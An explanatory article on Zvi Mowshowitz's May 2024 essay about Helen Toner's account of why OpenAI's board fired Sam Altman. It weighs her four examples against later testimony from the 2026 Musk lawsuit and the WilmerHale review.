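# Zvi Mowshowitz on Helen Toner's account of why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman (May 2024)

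## What was the post, and what was it responding to?

"OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks" is an essay that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published on 30 May 2024. It responded to a podcast interview, released two days earlier, in which Helen Toner, a former director of the AI company OpenAI, explained why she and three fellow directors had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman had won his job back within five days and still held it when the interview came out. Mowshowitz summarised what Toner said, sorted her claims by how serious he thought they were, and concluded that the board had good reason to fire Altman but botched it.

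Toner is an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and resigned after Altman's return. The interview was her first long one since the law firm WilmerHale finished its inquiry into the firing.

Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes long and frequent commentary on AI news. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose, mostly online movement, many of whose members fear that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. He already had a view of Altman before the interview. In a comment on his previous post about the company, *OpenAI fallout* (2024), a reader quoted him as having written two months earlier that he liked Altman, who "strives for what he believes is good", but that by all reports "you cannot trust what this man tells you".

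### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most kinds of work, benefits everyone. They then found that the research would need billions of dollars of computing power, more than they had planned for. So in March 2019 they created, under the nonprofit, a commercial company that OpenAI (2019) described as "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

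The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that OpenAI's obligation to its mission came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, a handful of people with nothing to gain from OpenAI's profits could dismiss its chief executive for the mission's sake. But they could only do that job if they knew what was going on inside the company, and by their own account, their trouble with Altman was over getting that information.

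OpenAI changed this structure in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about $130 billion of shares in the business and remains in control, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

### The firing of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Toner, Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora). On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman.

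OpenAI (2023) announced that after "a deliberative review process" the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. The announcement named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair of the board. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. The directors gave no example of anything Altman had said or concealed, so people guessed at their reasons. One theory was that some technical advance had frightened the directors, which Toner rejected in the interview.

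Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and he returned on 22 November. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board, which Bret Taylor chaired.

### Why late May 2024 mattered

Toner's account might have attracted much less notice in March, before Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the middle of May. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Leike followed Sutskever within hours. They had led the Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to keep AI systems far more intelligent than people under human control. On 17 May Leike wrote publicly that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

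OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company had failed to provide it. Mowshowitz said it would be nonsense for OpenAI to argue that the wording left room for interpretation, or that it could have handed over most of the computing power in the project's fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, on 28 May, the day Toner's interview appeared.

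The other scandal that month concerned OpenAI's exit agreements. On 17 May the reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it. According to a passage of Piper's report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, after a period of service. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. The story came out because one departing safety researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had declined to sign.

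Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in any document. He called the matter one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company, and added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have."

Four days later Vox published leaked documents that made this harder to accept. Business Insider highlighted one set of incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, that contained the provisions for taking equity back. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman had known after all. Altman's signature does not prove that he read every clause, but Mowshowitz argued that this was not a routine clause that lawyers would slip in without asking. He also pointed out that OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, yet its chief operating officer signed exit papers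 with the same kind of language as late as 29 April.

The way OpenAI collected the signatures also looked bad. It gave departing employees seven days to sign, although their original contract allowed sixty, and discouraged at least one of them from consulting a lawyer. It did extend the deadline when people objected. Mowshowitz talked to someone who drafts employment agreements and had come forward to defend OpenAI's practice as mostly standard, and even this person thought seven days was unreasonably short.

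OpenAI reversed its position on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop the language from its exit papers and to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

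Mowshowitz welcomed this but thought it fell short. He doubted that the message legally bound OpenAI. It also left the company in control of tender offers, the organised sales where equity holders could cash out, so a critic might keep their equity but never be able to sell it.

All this made people more willing to listen to Toner. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, observed that people could have dismissed her remarks as sour grapes had they come alone. But the affair is less relevant to the firing than its timing suggests. It could explain why former employees who agreed with the old board might have kept quiet in November 2023, and it damaged Altman's general credibility, but the exit papers are not evidence of what he told his directors in 2022 and 2023.

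### The interview and the form of the post

*What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) is a 40-minute episode of The TED AI Show, hosted by Bilawal Sidhu. When it came out, Toner said they had recorded it a few weeks earlier, so she was probably speaking before most of the May revelations. She and McCauley had also just published an article in *The Economist* that drew on their time at OpenAI to argue that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

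The discussion of the firing takes up less than eight minutes of the recording. Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright, and she gave four examples. The conversation then moved on to regulation, and Mowshowitz remarked that he would never have changed the subject there, with so many questions still to ask.

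His post has two parts. The first follows the recording in timestamped notes on what Toner or Sidhu said, with Mowshowitz's own comments nested beneath them. This layout lets a reader check his opinion against the claim that prompted it, although a remark such as "This is where it went off the rails", on the weeks of secret discussion before the firing, appears among the descriptions. The second part is an essay under short headings. In it he asks what the public could have learned earlier, goes through the new board's reply to Toner phrase by phrase, and tries to work out why the directors failed. He cross-posted both parts to LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, where readers added objections and further evidence.

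### His notes on regulation

The notes on the rest of the interview have little to do with Altman, but they show where Mowshowitz and Toner part company.

Asked what there was to worry about, Toner began with decisions about credit, housing and criminal justice, then went on to military uses and, as AI improves, hacking. Sidhu brought up Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, which uses facial recognition to turn away people who are suing its parent company. Toner thought this differed from older practices only in degree, but still called for a fresh look at the rules. Mowshowitz found the hostility to facial recognition odd, given how unreliable human eyewitnesses are. He believed that mistaken or coached witnesses put innocent people in jail far more often than false matches by machines do. He was concerned instead that once recognition becomes very cheap, fast and accurate, people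 will put it to uses that nobody would have paid for before.

They agreed more on personal data. Toner suggested drawing a line at the sale of data, because a coffee shop knowing its regulars' habits is different from the shop passing them to every other corporation. Mowshowitz called the intuition promising, since he too minded local knowledge less than universal sharing, but he expected it to be hard to write into law. He had seen no principled rule for what businesses may track, and he was unimpressed by the European Union's attempts. For phone scams, he proposed a small refundable tax on calls and emails.

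Toner's example of good AI policy was rules that let the government see what companies are doing, such as the disclosure requirements for advanced systems in President Biden's 2023 executive order. She also said that methods for evaluating those systems were still poor and worth working on. Mowshowitz recorded this without objection. He accepted her reasons why AI is hard to regulate, which were that it is many different things, it keeps changing, and nobody agrees where it is heading, and he added industry lobbying to them. He was less satisfied with her answer on openly released models. Toner pointed out that Hugging Face, a site that hosts them, will take down harmful ones, which at least limits their spread. Mowshowitz replied that this helps for now but will not stop anyone determined, and he felt that she had mostly dodged the important implications.

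Mowshowitz lost patience when Sidhu asked Toner to describe a good future and a bad one. In her bad future, AI systems make many decisions that nobody can question. She mentioned existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects, and then cited Kamala Harris's line that losing health care can be existential for the person who loses it. "Seriously, what the hell?" Mowshowitz wrote. He granted that people might gradually and willingly hand over control until the world was worth nothing, and he noted that nobody had a plan to prevent it. But he thought her bad future looked too much like the present with its existing faults, and that her good future amounted to solving today's problems. He guessed that she was deliberately trying to stay grounded and thought she overdid it.

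Mowshowitz had criticized Toner, which gives his siding with her against Altman a little more weight. It adds only a little because his complaint was that she worried too little about AI, and a writer who worries more has at least as much reason to want a board that can remove a chief executive.

### The lawsuit that put the participants under oath

In May 2024 readers had to weigh Toner's word against OpenAI's reply. Sworn testimony came later, in a lawsuit over a different matter. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024. He alleged that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft, a major investor, of aiding the breach. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon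 Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust, the for-profit structure undone, and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor to his own AI company, xAI.

The firing came up in the case because Musk presented himself as a victim of the same deceptive conduct that the old board had noticed. Jurors in Oakland, California, heard from both Toner and McCauley about the decision to dismiss Altman, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman testified on 12 May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and added that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

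On 18 May, after three weeks of trial and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal and called the outcome a "calendar technicality". The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The court made no finding on whether Altman had lied to the board. Even a ruling on Musk's allegations might not have settled Toner's, because his claims concerned what OpenAI's leaders owed to a donor and a charity, and Altman's honesty with his directors came up mainly as a question of his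 credibility as a witness.

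## Did Altman deceive the board? Toner's four examples and how Mowshowitz judged them

The jury did not settle whether Altman deceived the board, so the answer depends on what Toner alleged and how well each allegation has held up. She did not say which of her four examples involved outright lying and which involved withholding or misrepresenting information. Mowshowitz asked for clarification and reported, without saying who told him, that Altman had withheld information about the launch of ChatGPT and his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund but had not lied about either. The accusation of lying therefore rests on her other two examples, about safety reviews and an attempt to remove her from the board, and on whatever she felt unable to share.

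Another LessWrong user went through the interview line by line in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* (2024), asking whether each claim was true, how much it would matter, and whether anything besides someone's word supported it. The user gave little weight to general complaints about a "toxic culture", guessing that a journalist could find five employees at almost any large company who would make such complaints anonymously. Mowshowitz was more willing to take Toner at her word, and he and the user reached very different conclusions from much the same facts.

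### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner said of the November 2022 release, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Mowshowitz thought this was "nowhere near as crazy as it now sounds", because the launch was quiet and nobody foresaw the reaction. He still thought a chief executive should tell the board about a new product. He called the omission a serious failure of process, but one that would not have been a very big deal on its own.

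Altman gave a similar defense in an interview after Toner's, saying that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about the company's release plans. The Atlantic had earlier reported that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. The LessWrong evaluator accepted that Toner's claim was true but saw no clear misconduct, since nobody had shown that Altman had broken any board rule about such launches.

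At the 2026 trial, Toner testified that the news did not surprise her when she saw screenshots on Twitter, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She came to believe that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. But Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, said that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company.

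Zilis is hardly a neutral witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from her deposition. But her memory is compatible with Toner's, since people can be alarmed by something without being surprised. Complaints made after the launch cannot show that Altman disobeyed the board by launching. But if Zilis is right, he would have known from them that directors wanted to hear about important matters from him, and the directors still had to find out about the Startup Fund for themselves the following year.

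### Who owned the Startup Fund

The $175 million fund invested in young companies. Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned it, while constantly presenting himself as an independent director who had "no financial interest in the company". Mowshowitz thought this was potentially a huge thing to hide.

In her deposition, excerpted in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner explained how the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. At a dinner, founders and investors asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure and possible conflicts of interest. He emailed the board and some executives to understand it better, and the directors learned of Altman's ownership in the exchange that followed. They worried first about fairness to OpenAI's investors, because the company was lending the fund's start-ups engineering expertise and might get nothing back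 for it. Later they became concerned about Altman's independence. The reporter Keach Hagey described a slower discovery in her account of the firing in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. As Futurism's *Trial by Fire* summarised it, a director heard by chance in the summer of 2023 of a problem with the fund's payouts, and months of obfuscation followed before the board learned that Altman owned it.

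OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, that this was always going to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. He gave up ownership that spring. According to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026), Altman testified that he had served as general partner, the role that controls a fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone with equity would have triggered "adverse tax consequences". He also said he never received money from the fund. Both explanations may be true, but they don't explain why he did not tell the board.

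The LessWrong evaluator also searched for public statements in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI and found none. The closest was his answer to a half-joking question at a 2023 Senate hearing, when he said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in the company. The evaluator's verdict on the whole example was "shrug", though Toner may have meant things Altman had said in board meetings.

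Mowshowitz also reasoned that if the fund gave Altman a financial interest in OpenAI, he was not an independent director, and the board did not have the independent majority that OpenAI said it had. The head count supports him only for part of 2023. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, and counting Altman, four would have had a stake, the others being Brockman, Sutskever and the early investor Reid Hoffman. Then Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left, as Fortune (2023) reported. Of the remaining six, Brockman and Sutskever had equity, so counting Altman would have made it three out of six, which is not a minority.

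It is harder to show that he had such a stake. The fund invested in other companies, so owning it did not mean owning part of OpenAI. Toner said in her deposition that Altman had "a financial stake in the fund", which contradicts OpenAI's account. Even that would have given him at most an indirect interest in OpenAI, for instance if the start-ups did well because OpenAI helped them. Mowshowitz hedged by writing that it "sure sounds like" a financial interest. His argument would have been stronger with a stricter definition of independence. If employees cannot be independent directors, then only Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo qualified in November 2023, and the board lacked an independent majority regardless of who owned the fund.

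Altman later turned out to have another interest in OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, he acknowledged under questioning at the trial that he had an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, and Musk's lawyer suggested that he had misled the Senate. This stake tied him more directly to OpenAI's profits than the fund did, but Toner did not describe it and Mowshowitz did not base his reasoning on it.

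### What Altman told the board about safety

Toner said that on several occasions Altman gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Mowshowitz commented, "Repeatedly outright lying about safety practices seems like a very big deal?"

But Toner had not called this lying. A chief executive can give inaccurate information because he is misinformed or careless. Mowshowitz had some reason to read her that way, because she had accused Altman of lying in some cases and the clarification ruled out two of her four examples. But he was guessing which cases she meant, and he wrote as if she had told him. The LessWrong evaluator kept to her wording and concluded that this could be serious, but that she had given no details to judge it by.

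The details came out later. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises Hagey's account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. In her deposition, excerpted by Heath, McCauley confirmed that both matters contributed to the decision to fire him.

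The three enhancements are the best evidence for Toner's claim about safety, because Altman allegedly told the directors something specific that they could check against what the committee had done. This evidence does not show whether he knew the statement was false. The procedures were rough at the time (Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over the years), and he might have lost track of what had been approved. McCauley's confirmation is also limited, because a lawyer described each incident to her and she agreed only that it had been a factor in the firing.

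Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified about another safety episode. She said Altman told her that, according to OpenAI's legal department, GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer at the time, whose account did not match, and she made sure the model went through the review anyway. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* named the model, and AI Directory reported the rest of her account.

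Altman said this to Murati, not to the board, so it is not an example of what Toner described, but it suggests that someone else who had to rely on him about safety reviews had the same trouble. Sutskever and McCauley also testified about the episode, but they add little to Murati's account. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots. Sutskever got those screenshots from Murati and sent them to the directors in a memo, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He never asked Kwon about the episode and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position on the matter.

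### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers that seemed to criticise OpenAI and treat its rival Anthropic more favourably. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data at the time, and Altman was unhappy with her. Toner thought the press had made far too much of the paper. She said the important point was that Altman afterwards "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board. By then, in late October, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him.

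Toner did not say what the lie was, but newspapers had already described one. The New York Times reported that Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal reported, more mildly, that Altman had "left a misleading perception" of what another director thought.

Mowshowitz considered this by far the worst of the four examples. If it was true, he wrote, "the board absolutely needed to fire Altman. Period." He thought a board must consider firing a chief executive who lies to it about important things, and must fire one who lies in order to control it. His post gives little argument beyond "You have one job". The reasoning is presumably that a working board can deal with most kinds of misconduct, but not if the person it supervises is choosing its members by deceiving them.

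Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to fire Altman. If a director loyal to him had replaced Toner, the vote might have been three against three. Toner testified about two other times Altman took an interest in who sat on the board. She said that in April 2023 he proposed that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest that did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on. She also said that he considered donating several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board, and dropped the idea after three directors objected.

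Mowshowitz also put the question to several AI chatbots, which answered that the board should consider firing Altman but could plausibly have reprimanded him and changed company policy instead. The milder option had some merit, since the directors had caught the alleged lie by comparing notes and could have kept doing that. But a board that has to check every private conversation with its chief executive is already in trouble, and a reprimand would have warned Altman that some directors were turning against him.

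The LessWrong evaluator agreed that the accusation would be serious if true but judged the evidence for it "equivocal", and leaned towards thinking that Altman had not egregiously tried to mislead the board. Only Toner had made the accusation under her own name. The newspapers relied on anonymous sources, who might have been Toner and McCauley themselves, and nobody had published the directors' notes. Altman had said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. The new board had also kept him on after the WilmerHale review, though its members might have done so even if they believed Toner.

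McCauley has since testified, answering yes when a lawyer asked whether one of the incidents behind the firing was Altman's misrepresentation that she had said Toner should "obviously leave the board". At the trial, the jury heard from Toner that Altman had said this to Sutskever about another director, who denied it (Field and Lopatto, 2026, also in The Verge's live coverage). McCauley's testimony is stronger evidence than was available in 2024, because she knows whether she said it. But Altman was not talking to her, so her testimony cannot settle what words he used.

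In his deposition, Sutskever called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI to publish such a paper. He said he had discussed Toner's leaving with Altman and, "at least at one point, I expressed support". So Altman did not invent the idea that a fellow director might want her gone, and he may have had an honest case for removing her. But this does not excuse him if he attributed the same opinion to McCauley without grounds. The timing of Sutskever's decision also matters. If he backed the removal because he thought McCauley did, the false report had influenced him.

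In his notes on the interview, Mowshowitz treated the accusation as conditional ("If the accusation" is true). In the essay below them, he wrote that "we got explicit confirmation that Altman lied to the board", and by the end he was stating it as fact. In between, he discussed the reply from Bret Taylor, the new board's chair. He thought it disputed none of Toner's claims and looked "awfully close to a corroboration". But not denying an accusation doesn't confirm it. Toner strengthened the claim by putting her name to it, since until then it had come from anonymous sources. Still, "confirmation" is too strong a word, because she was the target of the alleged lie and had heard about it from others.

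### Can excusable incidents add up to a damning pattern?

Toner granted that Altman could always produce an innocent explanation for any one incident. She said that after years of this, the four directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them. Mowshowitz added that when someone presents a long list of bad incidents, people tend to judge the whole list by its worst item, or even its weakest, and so miss what the incidents add up to. He also thought it hard to dismiss a complaint shared by two executives and every director except Altman and Brockman.

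This reasoning is sound if the incidents are independent. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each of the four is twice as likely under a deceitful chief executive as under a merely disorganised one. One incident then doubles the odds of deceit, and four independent ones multiply them by sixteen. But if all four reports depend on one person's reading of events, the odds may only slightly more than double, because a mistake in that reading would undermine all four. The directors also picked their examples from several years of dealings with Altman, and people who already distrust someone will notice more reasons to do so.

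Toner's examples have different kinds of support. Altman accepts that he did not tell the board about ChatGPT in advance, and OpenAI acknowledges that he owned the fund, so those facts do not depend on the old board's word. But these are also the two examples that Mowshowitz clarified did not involve a lie. For the two more serious accusations, the main named witnesses are Toner and McCauley, who fired Altman together and then published an article together. The executives were less independent than Mowshowitz supposed. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Sutskever took most or all of his screenshots from Murati, and that Toner testified that their concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

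Mowshowitz later wrote in *OpenAI #12* that Hagey's article had definitively answered most of the important remaining questions. It did supply specifics that Toner had left out. But Hagey drew on interviews with insiders, and where those insiders later testified, their testimony should not count as separate confirmation of what they told her.

The LessWrong evaluator was sympathetic to the pattern argument but wanted "lots of solid evidence of medium-grade misconduct" before accepting it. The false report about GPT-4's enhancements and the words attributed to McCauley are closer to that standard now than they were in 2024. But a disorganised chief executive can produce a similar pattern without intending to deceive. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" for the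 firing and spoke of Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. A board that gets most of its information from one person has grounds to replace him if that information is repeatedly wrong or incomplete, whatever the reason. Mowshowitz's claim that Altman lied also requires evidence of intent, and the four examples provide much less of that.

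## Who has backed or disputed Toner's account?

Besides what the directors had seen themselves, Toner cited two executives who, she said, began telling the board in October 2023 about their own experiences with Altman. They said they could not trust him, that he was creating a toxic atmosphere (she recalled the phrase "psychological abuse") and that he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI. They saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change. According to Toner, they supported these claims with screenshots and documents, and later tried to play down what they had told the board.

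### The two executives

She did not name them. But The New York Times had already reported, in an article quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, that Murati and Sutskever had both shared worries about Altman with the board. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had approached the board. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, or had supported the decision. Murati told staff that individual directors had come to her for feedback, and that she had told them nothing Altman did not already know.

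These denials concerned who had approached whom and who wanted Altman gone, and neither lawyer said that the complaints did not exist. Sutskever's October 2025 deposition weakened his denial. He said that he had discussed Altman with the three outside directors, had thought the appropriate action was "Termination", and had been considering it for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner testified that a starting point for the firing was when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with what his lawyer said.

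Murati's position is less clear. She has since testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive, which supports Toner on trust. But complaining to the board about him doesn't necessarily mean she wanted him fired, and Toner may have conflated what two people told her in separate conversations.

### Sutskever's memo

After their talks with Sutskever, the outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots, a request he thought most likely came from D'Angelo. He sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page, which began, "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", he also accused Altman of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. The memo had sections titled "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", and another about the deployment safety board. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

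Murati supplied several of the stories, as well as most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about them, and he had not spoken to Diane Yoon either, although she had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. The memo suggested that the directors might want to talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors ever did. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not checked with the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him, but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

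Some of the entries also fall short of the opening charge. In one, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions set by Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. Altman's response shows indecision, and perhaps cowardice, rather than lying. A stronger entry concerned Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This was firsthand testimony, although Sutskever's lawyer cut off the questioning before he could say whether he considered it a lie.

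All this weakens Mowshowitz's argument that nobody should easily dismiss a complaint shared by two executives and every director except Altman and Brockman. Mowshowitz counted Sutskever twice, as an executive and as a director, so the complaint came from five people rather than six. Much of what Sutskever gave the other directors was Murati's evidence in his words. But those directors also had evidence of their own. They knew without the memo that they had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that McCauley denied the opinion Altman had allegedly attributed to her. It is more accurate to say that there were two main bodies of evidence, one from the directors' own dealings with Altman and one from Murati's.

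Sutskever had little to gain by standing by the memo. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he confirmed that the memo's opening charge had been his view at the time.

### People outside the group

Other people have complained about Altman independently of Murati. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for him at OpenAI for two years, wrote on Twitter that Altman had always been nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions", and was deceptive and manipulative towards others. The LessWrong evaluator considered this the most concerning testimony from a named person. Irving did not say what the lies were.

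In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, after speaking to more than a hundred people. They drew on memos that Sutskever and Amodei had compiled at OpenAI, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Marantz said in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that they had found no smoking gun, only many small incidents. Farrow said most of their sources felt they could not rely on Altman for "any baseline of truth", even about trivial things.

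One of the incidents Farrow described closely resembles the allegation about McCauley. Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI then, of working against him, and named another executive as his source. When they called in that executive, who denied having said it, Altman denied having made the claim. If this is accurate, Altman had attributed an opinion to an absent colleague years before he allegedly did it to McCauley. But the Amodeis now run a company that competes with his, so their account serves their interests.

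Farrow also gave a reason to be careful with the number of accusers. People across the industry had repeated lurid claims about Altman's private life to him as common knowledge, but he investigated them for months and found no evidence. Rivals, including intermediaries of Musk, were actively spreading the claims. The complaints about Altman's honesty are better documented, but some of the hundred people may have been repeating what they had heard from each other.

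### Bret Taylor's reply and the WilmerHale review

Taylor, the chair of the new board, responded to the interview for OpenAI. "We are disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues," he said. He added that an independent review had found that the old board did not fire Altman over concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its AI development, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. He also pointed out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

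Mowshowitz told his readers to notice the exact words of Taylor's reply. The review's finding about investors, customers and business partners did not contradict Toner, because she had accused Altman of deceiving his directors. Partly for this reason, Mowshowitz read the reply as nearly corroborating her account. But Taylor would probably have issued much the same statement if he believed Toner's examples were false, since a point-by-point rebuttal would have kept the story in the news. His silence on the details is therefore weak evidence either way.

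Mowshowitz wrote that Toner had made no claims about product safety, although one of her four examples was that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Mowshowitz had called that "a very big deal" earlier in the post. These statements are compatible, because a director might think a product is safe and still object when the chief executive misreports how the company checked it. But Mowshowitz did not draw this distinction, and McCauley's deposition makes it a narrow one, because she agreed that what Altman said about the joint safety committee with Microsoft had contributed to the firing.

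Taylor was quoting a summary of the WilmerHale review that OpenAI published in March 2024. The law firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. It found that the firing followed "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

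Mowshowitz does not mention that last finding, which bears directly on his view that the board had to fire Altman for a lie told to control it. A commenter under *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* guessed that lying to the board would mandate removal, and inferred that WilmerHale had found no such lies. The LessWrong evaluator thought that "mandate" probably meant a legal obligation, and could not tell whether the alleged lies would create one. The evaluator's reading is more plausible, because a law firm can conclude that directors were free to keep a chief executive without implying that they ought to. But Mowshowitz should have mentioned the finding, because it was the closest thing to a judgement on Altman's behaviour in the published findings.

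He also left out WilmerHale's finding that the old board's announcement, which had called Altman "not consistently candid", "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This would have helped him, because it means the directors had given their real reason. The finding does not settle whether they were right about Altman, and Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) observed that the summary did not explain where the loss of trust came from.

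When the review ended, Taylor said that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The new board included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. If Taylor was speaking for the whole board, D'Angelo had come to accept Altman as chief executive, but he could still have believed that Altman had misled him. Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary, could also have outvoted D'Angelo.

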